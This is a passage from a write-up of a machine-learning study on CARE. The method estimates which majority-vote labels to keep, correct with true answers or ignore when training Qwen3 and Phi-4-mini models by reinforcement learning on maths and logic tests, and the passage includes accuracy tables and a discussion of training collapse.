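| Five agree on a wrong answer, three are right | 5.7 |
| Four agree on a wrong answer, one is right, three give other wrong answers | 4.7 |
| Five agree on a wrong answer, three give other wrong answers | 2.8 |
| Five agree on the right answer, three are wrong | 0 |

In the first case, the majority label rewards every wrong solution and penalizes the three right ones. Correcting the label reverses this, so training reinforces the right solutions. In the third case, the true answer stops the model from learning a mistake, but there is no right solution to reinforce. Labels are therefore most valuable for problems the model usually gets wrong but sometimes solves.

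Computing this gap requires the true answer, so their method, CARE, estimates the gap. One small classifier predicts whether the majority label is right, and another estimates how much a correction would help. Both use the model's internal activations, the lengths of its solutions and the distribution of its answers, and they learn from the true answers obtained so far. In most of the maths experiments, CARE kept the 25% of majority labels that seemed most reliable, obtained true answers for 20% of the problems and ignored the other 55%.

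The table shows average accuracy on six maths tests. Except with CARE, problems without a true answer kept their majority labels. The method in the "largest gaps" column uses the true answers to choose which labels to correct, so it wouldn't be possible in practice.

| Model | Majority labels only | 20% true, random | 20% true, largest gaps | 20% true, CARE | All true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.2% | 22.9% | 22.8% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
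| Qwen3-4B | 32.0% | 32.2% | 35.0% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5% | 35.5% | 39.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 26.3% | 26.2% | 27.6% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

These are probably the scores of the best version saved during each run, since Wang, Lu and colleagues set out to maximise that score. If so, continuing to train on majority labels does more damage than the first column shows.

Obtaining true answers for randomly chosen problems barely helped, and training still collapsed. Rentschler and Roberts had kept training stable with true answers for only 10% of problems, but their reward was a logarithm, so one firm rejection could bring an extremely large penalty. A majority-vote reward can't fall below 0. If 20% of the problems have true answers, a model that gives the same answer to every problem still earns the full reward on the other 80%.

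Ignoring doubtful labels seems to matter as much as choosing which ones to correct. CARE did better than correcting the labels with the largest gaps, even though it had to estimate those gaps. Random selection also improved when Wang, Lu and colleagues discarded all the majority labels and trained only on the problems with true answers.

The number of true answers needed depends on the model and the task. For Qwen3-1.7B on maths, CARE matched training on all the true answers when it used 40% of them. On a set of logic puzzles, 20% was enough for the same model. It scored 21.0%, compared with 20.9% when trained on all the true answers and 3.6% when trained on majority labels alone. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and every task had a final answer that a program could compare with the true one.
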